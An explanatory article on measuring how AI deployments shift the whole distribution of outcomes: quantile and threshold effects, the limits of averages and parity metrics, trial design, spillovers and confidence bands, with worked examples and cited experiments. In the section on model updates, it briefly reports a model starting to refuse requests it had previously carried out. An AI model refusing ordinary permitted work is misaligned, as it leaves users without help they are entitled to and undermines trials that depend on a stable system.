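# Measuring how an AI deployment changes the whole distribution of outcomes

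## What averages and parity metrics leave out

A distributional evaluation of an AI deployment is an attempt to estimate how the deployment changed everyone's outcomes, including those of people far from the average. The deployment may be an assistant that answers employees' questions, or a decision system that scores loan applications or ranks job candidates. The outcome is whatever the evaluator measures about the people concerned, such as weekly earnings, minutes per task, or whether an application succeeded.

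Most evaluations report the average effect, which is the mean difference between outcomes with and without the system. Teams that worry about fairness often add a parity metric, which compares groups of people under the new system. A deployment can leave many people worse off without either number showing it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in which a GPT-4 business assistant had no significant average effect on Kenyan entrepreneurs, although weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with it and stronger ones may have done over 15% better. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials of AI tools in software and medicine and finds that effects varied in every field with the user, the task and the setting. For example, AI note-taking tools saved time mainly for doctors who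 had been slow at paperwork.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

The usual framework for this work gives each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result the person would have with the AI system, and Y(0) is the result they would have without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to observational studies.

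Only one of the two outcomes happens, because a claims handler who spends March with the assistant cannot also spend March without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who follows either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one for a year, so the test at the end gives a score under only one programme. Comparing the child's scores before and after would help only if the score would otherwise have stayed the same, and the data cannot confirm that.

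A population is easier to study than a person. Let E stand for the average over everybody. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], does not require both outcomes from the same person. It equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so some people can supply information about E[Y(1)] and others about E[Y(0)].

People who choose to use a tool may already differ from those who don't. Suppose a firm lets its staff choose whether to use an assistant, and those who opt in finish 60 tasks a week while the rest finish 50. If those who opted in would have finished 57 without the assistant, it added only three of the ten tasks that separate the groups. Holland shows more generally that when the effect is the same for everyone, the raw gap equals that effect plus the gap the two groups would have shown without the tool.

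Random assignment removes the second part. If a coin toss decides who gets access, access is independent of both potential outcomes, and the two groups differ only by chance. The difference between their mean outcomes then estimates the average effect, with more precision as the groups grow.

Studies without a coin toss have to argue for what the coin toss supplies. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, list three conditions for estimating effects of this kind:

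- Consistency: the outcome on record for a person with the system is that person's Y(1), and likewise for Y(0). This can fail if colleagues without access borrow answers from colleagues who have it.
- Exchangeability: among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the system is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Randomisation can secure this by design.
- Positivity: every type of person has some chance of getting the system and some chance of not getting it.

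Holland remarks that if effects vary widely from person to person, the average effect may be irrelevant to a particular person "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

### Distributions and quantiles

A distribution describes how often each value of an outcome occurs. One way to write it is as a function F(y), the share of people whose outcome is y or lower. A quantile is the value at which F(y) reaches a given share. For example, the 10th percentile of weekly earnings is the amount below which 10% of people fall, and the 50th percentile is the median.

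Randomisation identifies the distributions of outcomes with and without the system for the same reason that it identifies the averages. For example, F(300), the share of people earning £300 a week or less, is the mean of a variable that equals 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. The experiment can estimate this mean in each group like any other. Repeating this for every earnings level gives the full distribution for each group.

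The curves can be compared in two ways. A threshold effect is the change in the share of people below (or above) a fixed value that matters, such as a poverty line or a legal deadline. A quantile treatment effect is the difference in a given quantile with and without the system. If the 10th percentile of earnings drops from £240 to £210 while the 90th rises from £700 to £730, the mean may not change.

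Economists encountered this problem well before AI. In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006) studied Jobs First, a Connecticut welfare reform tested by random assignment. Labour supply theory predicted that the reform would change earnings and income differently at different points of the distribution, and the quantile treatment effects varied as predicted. In an earlier version of the paper, Bitler and colleagues noted a fall in earnings at the very top. The mean impacts missed much of this variation, and calculating separate means for school dropouts and other women did not help.

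### Three questions with different answers

Evaluators often treat three separate questions as one: how the distribution of outcomes changed, which kinds of people gained or lost, and how many individuals ended up worse off. An invented firm with four employees is enough to show how these questions differ.

| Employee | Experience | Tasks a day without the system | Tasks a day with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
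| Ana | New | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Ben | Experienced | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Chloe | New | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Dev | Experienced | 40 | 30 | −10 |

The four values are 10, 20, 30 and 40 either way, so the distribution does not change, and the average effect and every quantile treatment effect are zero. Yet new staff gained ten tasks each and experienced staff lost ten each, leaving half the firm worse off. If Ana and Ben were instead the new staff, and Chloe and Dev the experienced ones, each group's average effect would also be zero, even though half the firm would still be worse off.

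An experiment fills in only one of the two outcome cells in each row, so no evaluator ever sees a complete table like this. The missing outcomes matter more for some of the three questions than for others.

Comparing outcomes from two randomly assigned groups, one with the AI system and one without, is enough to measure how the system moves the distribution. The comparison shows the change at each position in the distribution rather than the change for each person. If the 10th percentile is lower in the group with the system, the bottom of the distribution is lower than it would have been without the system, but the people at the bottom may or may not be the same.

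To find out which kinds of people gained, an evaluator also needs to estimate the conditional average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], which is the average effect among people who share characteristics x. The evaluator has to record those characteristics before the deployment, because the system may change anything recorded later. As Bi and colleagues point out, the overall average effect, the average effect in a group and the conditional average effect all use the same formula, but condition on different amounts of information. Conditioning on more information preserves more of the variation, but the overall average is a single number, while the conditional average effect is an unknown function that becomes harder to estimate as the list of characteristics grows. Bi and colleagues also distinguish groups with poor outcomes from groups with unusual effects, since slow typists, for example,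 may be equally slow with and without the assistant.

The number of people who end up worse off is harder to determine. When higher outcomes are better, the fraction made worse off is the probability that Y(1) < Y(0), where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same person's outcomes with and without the system. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that a randomised trial identifies the distribution of each outcome but not how the two are paired within individuals. Dividing people into finer groups can narrow the possible values of this fraction, but the data usually still give only a range, because two people with identical records may respond in opposite ways. Kallus (2022) gives a simple example in *What's the Harm?*, an online test in which half of users click whichever version of a page they are shown. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made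 one half of the users start clicking and the other half stop.

Which of these an evaluator should care about most depends partly on values, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. An agency that wants fewer households in poverty has good reason to look at a threshold effect. A hospital that has promised to avoid harming patients will care more about the fraction made worse off. The average cannot replace either measure. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) notes that the average can be the same whether a few people benefit or nearly everyone does, and that a policymaker might respond quite differently to the two cases.

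### Parity metrics

Parity metrics come from a separate tradition, the study of discrimination by algorithms. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes them as formulas for how far protected groups, such as racial groups, are from parity with one another. There are many, and a few recur:

- Demographic parity holds when the system approves the same share of each group. The 80% rule is a looser version, under which the lowest group's approval rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's.
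- Equalized odds, in the plain description of *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022), means that the rate of each type of error, such as false positives, is similar across groups.
- Predictive parity holds when the people whom the system selects from each group do equally well, on average, on whatever the decision-maker wanted to predict.

Most such criteria cannot all hold at once, so somebody has to choose among them. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats that choice as both a philosophical and a mathematical problem. More importantly here, all the metrics in the list describe outcomes or decisions under one system, and none compares them with the situation without it.

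A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. With an AI system, it approves 40% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. Without the system, it would have approved 30% of the first group and 50% of the second. It approves 800 people either way, so the average effect on approvals is zero. An auditor who checked only the average and the parity metric would miss that the system led to 100 more approvals in the first group and 100 fewer in the second. These are net changes, so up to 300 applicants in the first group might have lost an approval they would otherwise have had, while 400 others gained one.

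The opposite error is to fail a system that benefits both groups. Suppose the system had approved 45% of the first group and 60% of the second, up from 30% and 50%. The ratio of the two new rates is 0.75, which fails the 80% rule.

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) extend this observation into a general criticism that parity metrics consider only treatment inside the algorithm, ignore inequality within groups, and accept any inequality the decision-maker can justify by "merit". In one of their constructed examples, an employer hires everyone who is worth the wage, and its hires from the first group are on average more productive than its hires from the second. A rule then requires predictive parity, and the employer complies by no longer hiring the less productive half of the second group. Parity now holds, but nobody has gained, and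 the people who lost their jobs were already among the lower earners.

Kasy and Abebe also used real records from Compas, a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical versions, one that shifted scores by a point in favour of Black defendants and against white defendants, and one that predicted reoffending perfectly. Among defendants with high scores, the gap between the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants was 12 percentage points under the shifted scores, 4 under the actual scores and zero under perfect prediction. Predictive parity therefore improved at each step, but inequality in jail time grew overall. The estimated racial gap in average jail time was about 12 days under the shifted scores and about 23 under each of the others. Across all defendants, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of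 jail time was 24 days under the shifted scores, 25 under the actual scores and 60 under perfect prediction. These figures depend on the assumption that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. They recommend that audits report the effect on a series of quantiles by default, for example every percentile.

Some fairness research uses causal methods, but usually for a different comparison. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) examines whether a protected attribute, such as race or sex, has a causal effect on the decision. A lender could answer that question about how its system treats people without knowing whom the system had helped or hurt compared with the old process.

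Parity metrics remain popular partly because they need little data. An auditor can compute a gap in approval rates from one system's logs, with no control group, and a large gap may be good reason to investigate discrimination whatever the lender did before. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more dismissive, seeing at best a "nebulous relationship" between the statistical properties of algorithms and what happens to people. Even without that stronger claim, a gap under one system is the wrong quantity for measuring a change.

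| Question | Quantity that answers it | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did outcomes change on average? | Average effect | Outcomes from randomly assigned groups |
| How did the distribution move? | Quantile treatment effects and threshold effects | The same |
| Which kinds of people gained or lost? | Conditional average effects | The same, plus characteristics recorded before the deployment |
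| How many individuals were worse off? | Fraction made worse off | The same, which usually gives only a range |
| Does the system treat groups alike? | Parity metrics | Group membership and decisions under one system, plus later results for some metrics |

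## Choosing the outcome, the people counted and the comparison

Comparing outcomes with and without an AI system requires deciding which outcome to measure, whose outcomes to include, and what "without" means. These choices can reverse the result, and a larger sample does not correct a bad choice.

### The outcome

Speed is usually the easiest outcome to measure, because most workplace software already logs it. Measuring quality requires graders or customer ratings. Income may matter more to the people affected, but it changes slowly and depends on pay rules as well as on the AI. The evaluator has to take the tool away and test people to learn what they can later do without help.

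An experiment at a large high school in Turkey shows how much these outcomes can differ. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on set problems and sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

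Only the practice period differed between the groups. The control classes used their books and notes. Some classes used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, whose instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Tutor was also told to give hints rather than answers. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
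|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 on average | 0.321 on average |
| GPT Base, compared with books and notes | +0.137 (48% better) | −0.054 (17% worse) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with books and notes | +0.361 (127% better) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tutors a success. Asking the students would not have corrected that judgment. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

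GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time. Its errors of logic sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, so they probably don't explain the exam results. The students' most common message was a request for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the tool as a crutch. The choice of outcome also affects conclusions about inequality. Both tutors narrowed the spread of scores during practice, but neither significantly changed the spread on the exam.

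The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what students had learned that day. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) waited about a week before bringing back undergraduates who had written an essay with or without AI.

A study can also measure an outcome too early in a chain of work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Developers became more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly describes developers who write much more code with AI without releasing as much new software.

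The usual sign of a poorly chosen outcome is that it improves while a later one, such as exam results, returned work or repeat complaints, gets worse or stays flat. It therefore helps to measure at least one other outcome that would reveal the most likely harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking for harms such as loss of skill, over-reliance and disrupted workflows, and measuring them the same way in both groups.

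### The people counted

Users are the easiest people to count because they have accounts. A customer-service assistant also affects customers, the colleagues who deal with its mistakes, and anyone who loses a job or never gets one because of it. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, part of the burden of faster coding fell on the people who had to review the code.

Most AI experiments cannot capture lost jobs. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger points out that in the best-known ones, researchers give workers a tool and compare them on the same task. Weaker workers often gain most. But a firm's decision to cut a job, or not to create one, happens outside the experiment, so narrower gaps on a task do not imply less inequality in the labour market.

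The evidence on jobs comes mostly from other kinds of study, and it is mixed. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% on online freelancing platforms. US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while in Denmark the effects were below 1%.

The choice of population can change the result of an evaluation. Suppose 100 workers earn £500 a week each, and a new system eliminates ten of their jobs while the other 90 workers' pay rises to £520. Average pay rises by £20 among those still employed, but it falls by £32 to £468 across all 100 if the ten who lost their jobs are counted as earning nothing. The losses are all at the bottom of the distribution, among people whom an evaluation of current staff leaves out.

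If more people drop out of one group than the other, the people who remain may no longer be comparable. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the list of people on the day of assignment and following everyone on it, including those who leave. Staff lists leave out people who were never hired, so an evaluator who wants to count them has to start from job applicants or a whole local labour market.

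### The unit of assignment

An experiment can randomize access to the AI by task, person, team or market. Smaller units give more precision for the same number of people. With randomization by task, every participant works both with and without the AI, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used this design with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR had trouble using the design in a second study, begun that August, because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

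Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR (2026) that they were not submitting certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR's new estimates were that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those AI would have helped most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection problem worse.

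Assigning whole people, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks. But it gives less precise estimates and may put off even more people who dislike working without AI. A task-level trial can show how task times shift, but not how monthly earnings would be distributed if everyone had the tool, because nobody in the trial spends a whole month with it or without it.

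Assigning whole teams or classrooms is better than assigning individuals when people share what they learn. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, which made it harder for students in different groups to help one another. This reduces the effective sample size because students in one class share a teacher and a timetable. A thousand students in fifty classes therefore provide less information than a thousand assigned one by one. The margin of error has to reflect the number of classes, or it will be too small.

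### The effect of access and the effect of use

Some people who are offered an AI system never open it, and some who are not offered it find a way to use it. The effect of access is the effect of the offer, so the evaluator compares everyone with an offer to everyone without one. The effect of use is the effect on people who use the system because of the offer. Under conditions explained below,

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using it with an offer − share using it without).

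Suppose an insurer offers an AI assistant to a random half of its claims handlers. Those with the offer complete 52 tasks a week on average and the rest complete 50, so the effect of access is two tasks a week. In the offered group, 60% use the assistant, while 20% of the other group use it through a colleague's account. Take-up differs by 40 percentage points, so the effect of use is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 tasks a week.

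The division works because the offer makes no difference to handlers who would use the assistant anyway, or to those who would ignore it. The whole difference must come from the 40% whose behaviour the offer changes, so an average gain of two tasks across all staff means that this group gained an average of five tasks each. The calculation doesn't measure how the assistant affected the 20% who would have used it regardless.

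The formula requires that the offer is random, that it affects outcomes only through use of the system, and that it causes nobody to avoid the system. The result will be wrong if the offer comes with a training day that helps people who never use the system, or if users pass its answers on to colleagues.

Evaluators sometimes compare the users in the offered group with the non-users instead. That throws away the randomisation and brings self-selection back in.

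The effect of access is normally the better main result for deciding whether to deploy, since an employer can offer a tool more easily than it can make people use it well. Kelly and colleagues recommend making it the primary analysis, with the effect of use as a check. Bastani and colleagues also took this approach, keeping five class sessions in their assigned groups even though the sessions went ahead without the planned arrangements, in some cases because laptops arrived late. The effect of use becomes more informative if take-up is likely to differ between the trial and a wider rollout.

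The same division works for threshold effects, because they are also differences between averages. If the offer reduces the share of handlers who miss a deadline by two points, use reduces it by five points. But dividing the change in a quantile, such as the 10th percentile, by the difference in take-up does not give the change in that quantile among the people whom the offer persuaded.

### Spillovers and two-stage randomisation

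Spillovers are most serious when people compete. If an AI tool helps some applicants write better letters for a fixed number of jobs, the extra jobs they get may all be ones that other applicants would have got. A trial that compares applicants with and without the tool in one city would show a benefit even if the number of people in work had not changed.

Two-stage randomisation can detect whether offering the AI to some people affects others at the same site. Researchers first randomly choose what share of people at each site will receive the offer, then randomly choose who receives it. Some sites have a share of zero, which shows what happens to people when nobody around them has the offer.

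In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used the design to study intensive job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. They grouped 235 local areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned the areas treatment shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In 2012 slides, Crépon and colleagues described the study as one of the first experiments to randomise explicitly at the level of the market.

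The slides contain preliminary estimates for people who were unemployed at the start. The outcome is whether they had a durable fixed-term contract six months later.

| Comparison | Everyone | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help, compared with others in areas running the programme | +2.8 points | +5.1 points |
| People not offered help in those areas, compared with people in 0% areas | −0.9 points | −3.9 points |
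| People offered help, compared with people in 0% areas | +1.9 points | +1.2 points |

The ordinary comparison within areas suggests a gain of 5.1 points for men. Most of that gap arose because men without the offer did worse than they would have done in an area with no programme. The remaining 1.2 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. There was no sign of displacement among women. The estimated drop of 0.9 points for all those without the offer, men and women together, is also too imprecise to rule out zero. If that estimate is right, the average effect across all job seekers in an area where half received the offer would be only half a point.

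In the fuller working paper, Crépon and colleagues reported that the gains were temporary and came partly at the expense of eligible people who did not receive the help, especially in weak labour markets. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

The design suits AI tools for job seekers, freelancers or online sellers, provided the evaluator can find many reasonably separate sites. The boundaries between sites are hard to draw, and the French areas may not have matched the markets in which people competed. Displacement spread thinly over a large market is also hard to detect. Spillovers can also be helpful, as when colleagues share tips they learned from an assistant, and the comparison within a site then understates the benefit.

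### When the AI changes who handles which case

Spillovers can even occur between cases that the same person handles. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to receive an AI agent that could conduct whole conversations about standard problems. These workers supervised the agent, took over when necessary, and handled all their other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled all their chats unaided.

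| Chats | Share of all chats | Change in duration | Change in customer rating (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3.2% | +0.055 (not statistically significant) |
| Suitable for the AI | 5.8% | −16.8% | −0.412 |
| Unsuitable for the AI | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.091 |

Customers with standard problems were noticeably less satisfied, while a much larger number who never dealt with the agent were slightly more satisfied. These changes roughly cancel out in the overall figures, which suggest slightly faster service of about the same quality. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger group's improvement to workers' attention. With the agent taking some of the load, workers switched away from their other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on chats the AI could not handle, while the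 paper describes pay for other chats as depending only on volume.

The trial changed who dealt with standard issues, but not how chats were routed or the mix of issues. This makes some natural comparisons misleading. The agent resolved 3,874 chats with no human involvement, so comparing only the chats that humans completed would have left these out of the AI group while keeping similar ones in the control group. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because the platform labelled every chat in both groups as suitable or unsuitable, whoever handled it.

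The evidence for their finer-grained results is weaker. Ratings fell by 0.928 points when the software handed over a chat because the customer was frustrated, but barely changed when it handed one over for a technical reason. Control chats had no handovers, so the researchers looked for similar control chats using twelve recorded characteristics. Customers who lose patience with an AI may rate more harshly in ways those characteristics do not capture.

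### Control groups, model updates and ageing results

"Without the system" should mean whatever people would otherwise be doing, which increasingly includes using other AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure how AI changes people's performance. The control groups in those researchers' studies had anything from basic internet search to human experts or other software. An effect measured against one of these is a poor guide to the effect measured against another.

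Kelly and colleagues want the AI to be the only difference between the groups, so they suggest giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. That makes sense for a lab trying to isolate its model's contribution. A firm deciding whether to replace its current process needs to compare the new system with that process, because the new interface is part of what it would deploy. In the Turkish experiment, the control classes had no laptops, so strictly speaking the results are for a laptop and a chatbot together.

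Contamination occurs when people in the control group use the AI being tested or a similar one. This makes the groups more alike, which can hide either harm or benefit. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blocking websites, keeping the groups physically apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules. The evaluator can then adjust for who actually used AI, although a free chatbot may not have the same effect as the system on trial.

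When hardly anyone is willing to work without AI, a trial can compare models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of AI training code run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of trial measures the value of an upgrade, but not how much either model improves on working without AI. Fixing the task also prevents people from withholding tasks they would hate to do by hand.

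Models can change in the middle of a trial too. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed a model refusing requests it had previously carried out, although its name hadn't changed. If an update reaches everyone with access at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a product that changed during the trial. If the update reaches only some of them, people in the same group receive different treatments. The best safeguard is a fixed version from the provider. Without one, the evaluator should log the version used in each interaction and recruit both groups over the same dates.

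Even a well-run trial goes out of date. The Turkish students used a 2023 model that got half the problems wrong, and current models are far stronger at mathematics. They may not be better for learning, though, because students could be even more tempted to rely on a tool that always gives the right answer. Later trials have tested different designs. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils in which human tutors supervised the AI's messages. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students.

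Users also change as they get better at working with AI and come to expect more of it. A phased rollout is an easy way to update old results. Many organisations cannot give everyone a new system at once anyway, and if they draw the order by lot, the people still waiting form a control group. If managers choose who goes first, the comparison needs stronger assumptions.

### What to write down before seeing the data

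A distributional study can produce many false positives. Testing ten quantiles of five outcomes in eight groups of people gives 400 results, and about 20 would pass the usual 5% test by chance if the system had no effect. Preregistration limits this problem by having the evaluator file a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data, and later report any departures from it.

For the insurer's claims assistant, the plan might look like this.

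| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Claims settled correctly per week |
| Outcomes that could reveal harm | Repeat complaints; accuracy in a test without the assistant after three months |
| Parts of the distribution | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles; share of handlers below the minimum target |
| People counted | Everyone employed on the day of assignment, including later leavers; customers for complaints |
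| Unit of assignment | Teams, because members share advice |
| Comparison | Current software, with a log of any other AI tools in use |
| Main effect | Effect of access, with the effect of use as a check |
| Groups to compare | Length of service and previous AI experience, both recorded beforehand |
| System | Model version, instructions and settings, with a rule for handling updates |
| Exclusions and missing data | Rules fixed before assignment |

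Kelly and colleagues add a list of ways the deployment could fail, such as staff ignoring the tool or putting in less effort, and how the evaluator would recognise each. They also recommend stating the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Detecting a difference in effects between groups takes roughly four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, and detecting rare harms can take far more.

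They recommend that a new claim about AI's effects meet a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false positives. This is awkward for studies of harm, because at any given sample size a stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss a real loss. They partly address this by asking for confidence intervals and for reports of all harms, whether or not they are statistically significant. The plan can go further by stating how large a loss the trial must be able to rule out before the deployment goes ahead.

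## Measuring how a randomised deployment shifts the distribution

After a randomised deployment, the evaluator has two lists of outcomes, one from people with access to the AI system and one from people without it. To compare the two distributions, the evaluator plots each list as a cumulative curve, measures the vertical and horizontal gaps between the curves, and adds a confidence band to account for chance variation.

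### Vertical and horizontal gaps

A group's cumulative curve gives, for each value y, the share of the group with an outcome of y or less. Drawing it only takes sorting and counting. If 140 of 1,000 claims handlers settle 30 claims or fewer a week, the curve's height at 30 is 14%.

Suppose the insurer with the AI claims assistant gets these results.

| Claims settled per week | Share at or below, without access | Share at or below, with access | Vertical gap |
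|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| 40 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 44% | −6 points |
| 60 | 77% | 66% | −11 points |
| 70 | 92% | 85% | −7 points |

The threshold effect at y is the vertical gap between the curves, F₁(y) − F₀(y), where F₁ is the curve with access and F₀ the curve without. More claims are better here, so the positive gap at 30 is a bad result. If the minimum target is 31 claims, access raises the share of handlers who miss it by 4 percentage points.

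The horizontal gap between the curves is the quantile treatment effect. At a share τ, it is the smallest value at which the curve with access reaches τ, minus the smallest value at which the curve without access does. The curve without access reaches 10% at 30 claims and the curve with access reaches it at 27, so the effect at the 10th percentile is −3 claims. The effect is about +3 at the median and +5 at the 90th percentile. Access raises the average by about two claims a week but lowers the bottom of the distribution.

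Gaps between cumulative curves can be hard to interpret. *Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui, 2024) also defines an effect on the share of people whose outcomes fall within an interval. At the insurer, the share settling between 41 and 60 claims falls from 52% to 41%, and the share settling more than 60 rises from 23% to 34%.

These are all effects of access. To get quantile effects of use, the evaluator has to rebuild both curves for the people whom the offer persuaded. *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation* (Dong and Shen, 2015) gives a formula for this. At the insurer, take-up is 60% with an offer and 20% without, so the offer persuaded 40%. Suppose 9% of the offered group use the assistant and settle 30 claims or fewer, against 3% of the other group. At 30 claims, the persuaded group's curve with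 the assistant is then (9 − 3) ÷ 40 = 15%. If 5% of the offered group and 7% of the other group don't use the assistant and settle 30 claims or fewer, the curve without it is (7 − 5) ÷ 40 = 5%. Repeating this for every number of claims gives two full curves, and the horizontal gap between them is the quantile effect of use for the persuaded group.

### When to report thresholds

A threshold effect is more useful to report than a quantile effect when a particular value already matters, such as a pass mark, a poverty line or a clinical cut-off. If a school learns only that the 10th percentile of exam scores rose by three marks, it still doesn't know how many more pupils passed.

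Thresholds also suit outcomes where many people share the same few values. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to an AI system whose answers have a median rating of 3 both before and after. The quantile effect at the median is zero, even if the share of answers rated 1 or lower fell from 20% to 10%. Threshold effects at every rating describe the whole change, and they stay the same if the ratings are relabelled in the same order.

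Earnings are lumpy too, because many people earn nothing. In the Connecticut welfare experiment that Bitler and colleagues studied, quantile effects on quarterly earnings during the first seven quarters were zero at almost all percentiles below the median, because both groups had zero earnings there. Yet the share of quarters with any earnings rose by 7.7 percentage points.

A threshold doesn't measure how far an outcome moves. A handler who drops from 31 claims to 30 counts the same as one who drops from 31 to 10, and a handler who drops from 25 to 10 doesn't count. An evaluator who sees the curves before choosing the threshold can also choose the one with the largest gap. Quantile effects are more informative for smooth outcomes with no natural cut-off, such as minutes per task, because they give the size of the change in the outcome's own units.

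### A band for the whole curve

A pointwise 95% interval covers the true effect 95% of the time at one quantile chosen in advance. But readers usually scan the curve for the quantile where the effect is worst, and with dozens of quantiles, some interval will often exclude zero by chance. A simultaneous 95% band contains the entire true curve 95% of the time, so it remains valid when readers choose a quantile after seeing the results.

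One way to build such a band for threshold effects is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment:

1. Draw people at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one. If the firm assigned whole teams, draw whole teams.
2. Recalculate the threshold effects. At each threshold, measure how many standard errors the new estimate is from the original, and keep only the largest distance.
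3. Repeat this many times, and find the number c that 95% of the largest distances do not exceed.
4. At every threshold, draw the band from c standard errors below the original estimate to c above it.

The multiplier is 1.96 for a pointwise interval, but c is larger because it has to cover the worst point on the curve. Hirata and colleagues use a shortcut that keeps the sample fixed and randomly flips the sign of each person's contribution to the estimate.

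Bands for quantile effects can come from the same calculation. The method in *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) starts with bands that jointly cover the two groups' cumulative curves, and converts each into a band for that group's quantiles. *Network and Panel Quantile Effects Via Distribution Regression* (2018) describes this step as rotating and flipping the band, which does not change its coverage. Before the conversion, *Quantile and Distribution Treatment Effects on the Treated with Possibly Non-Continuous Outcomes* (2024) limits the edges of the cumulative bands to between 0 and 1 and makes them non-decreasing. The lower edge of the effect band is the bottom of the treated group's quantile band minus the top of the control group's, and the upper edge is the top of the treated group's minus the bottom of the control group's.

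This method works for outcomes that bunch at particular values as well as for continuous ones. If the final band excludes zero at any point, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the system had no effect on the distribution.

Many studies still report only pointwise intervals. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, in which some people co-wrote a story with AI about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. On average, they felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to the issue than people who read an expert's story about it. In an exploratory analysis, most of the gain was in the lower quantiles, among answers that the issue had little to do with the person's life. The average gain is well supported, but the pointwise intervals are weaker evidence about where in the distribution it occurred.

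### What a $14 average hid

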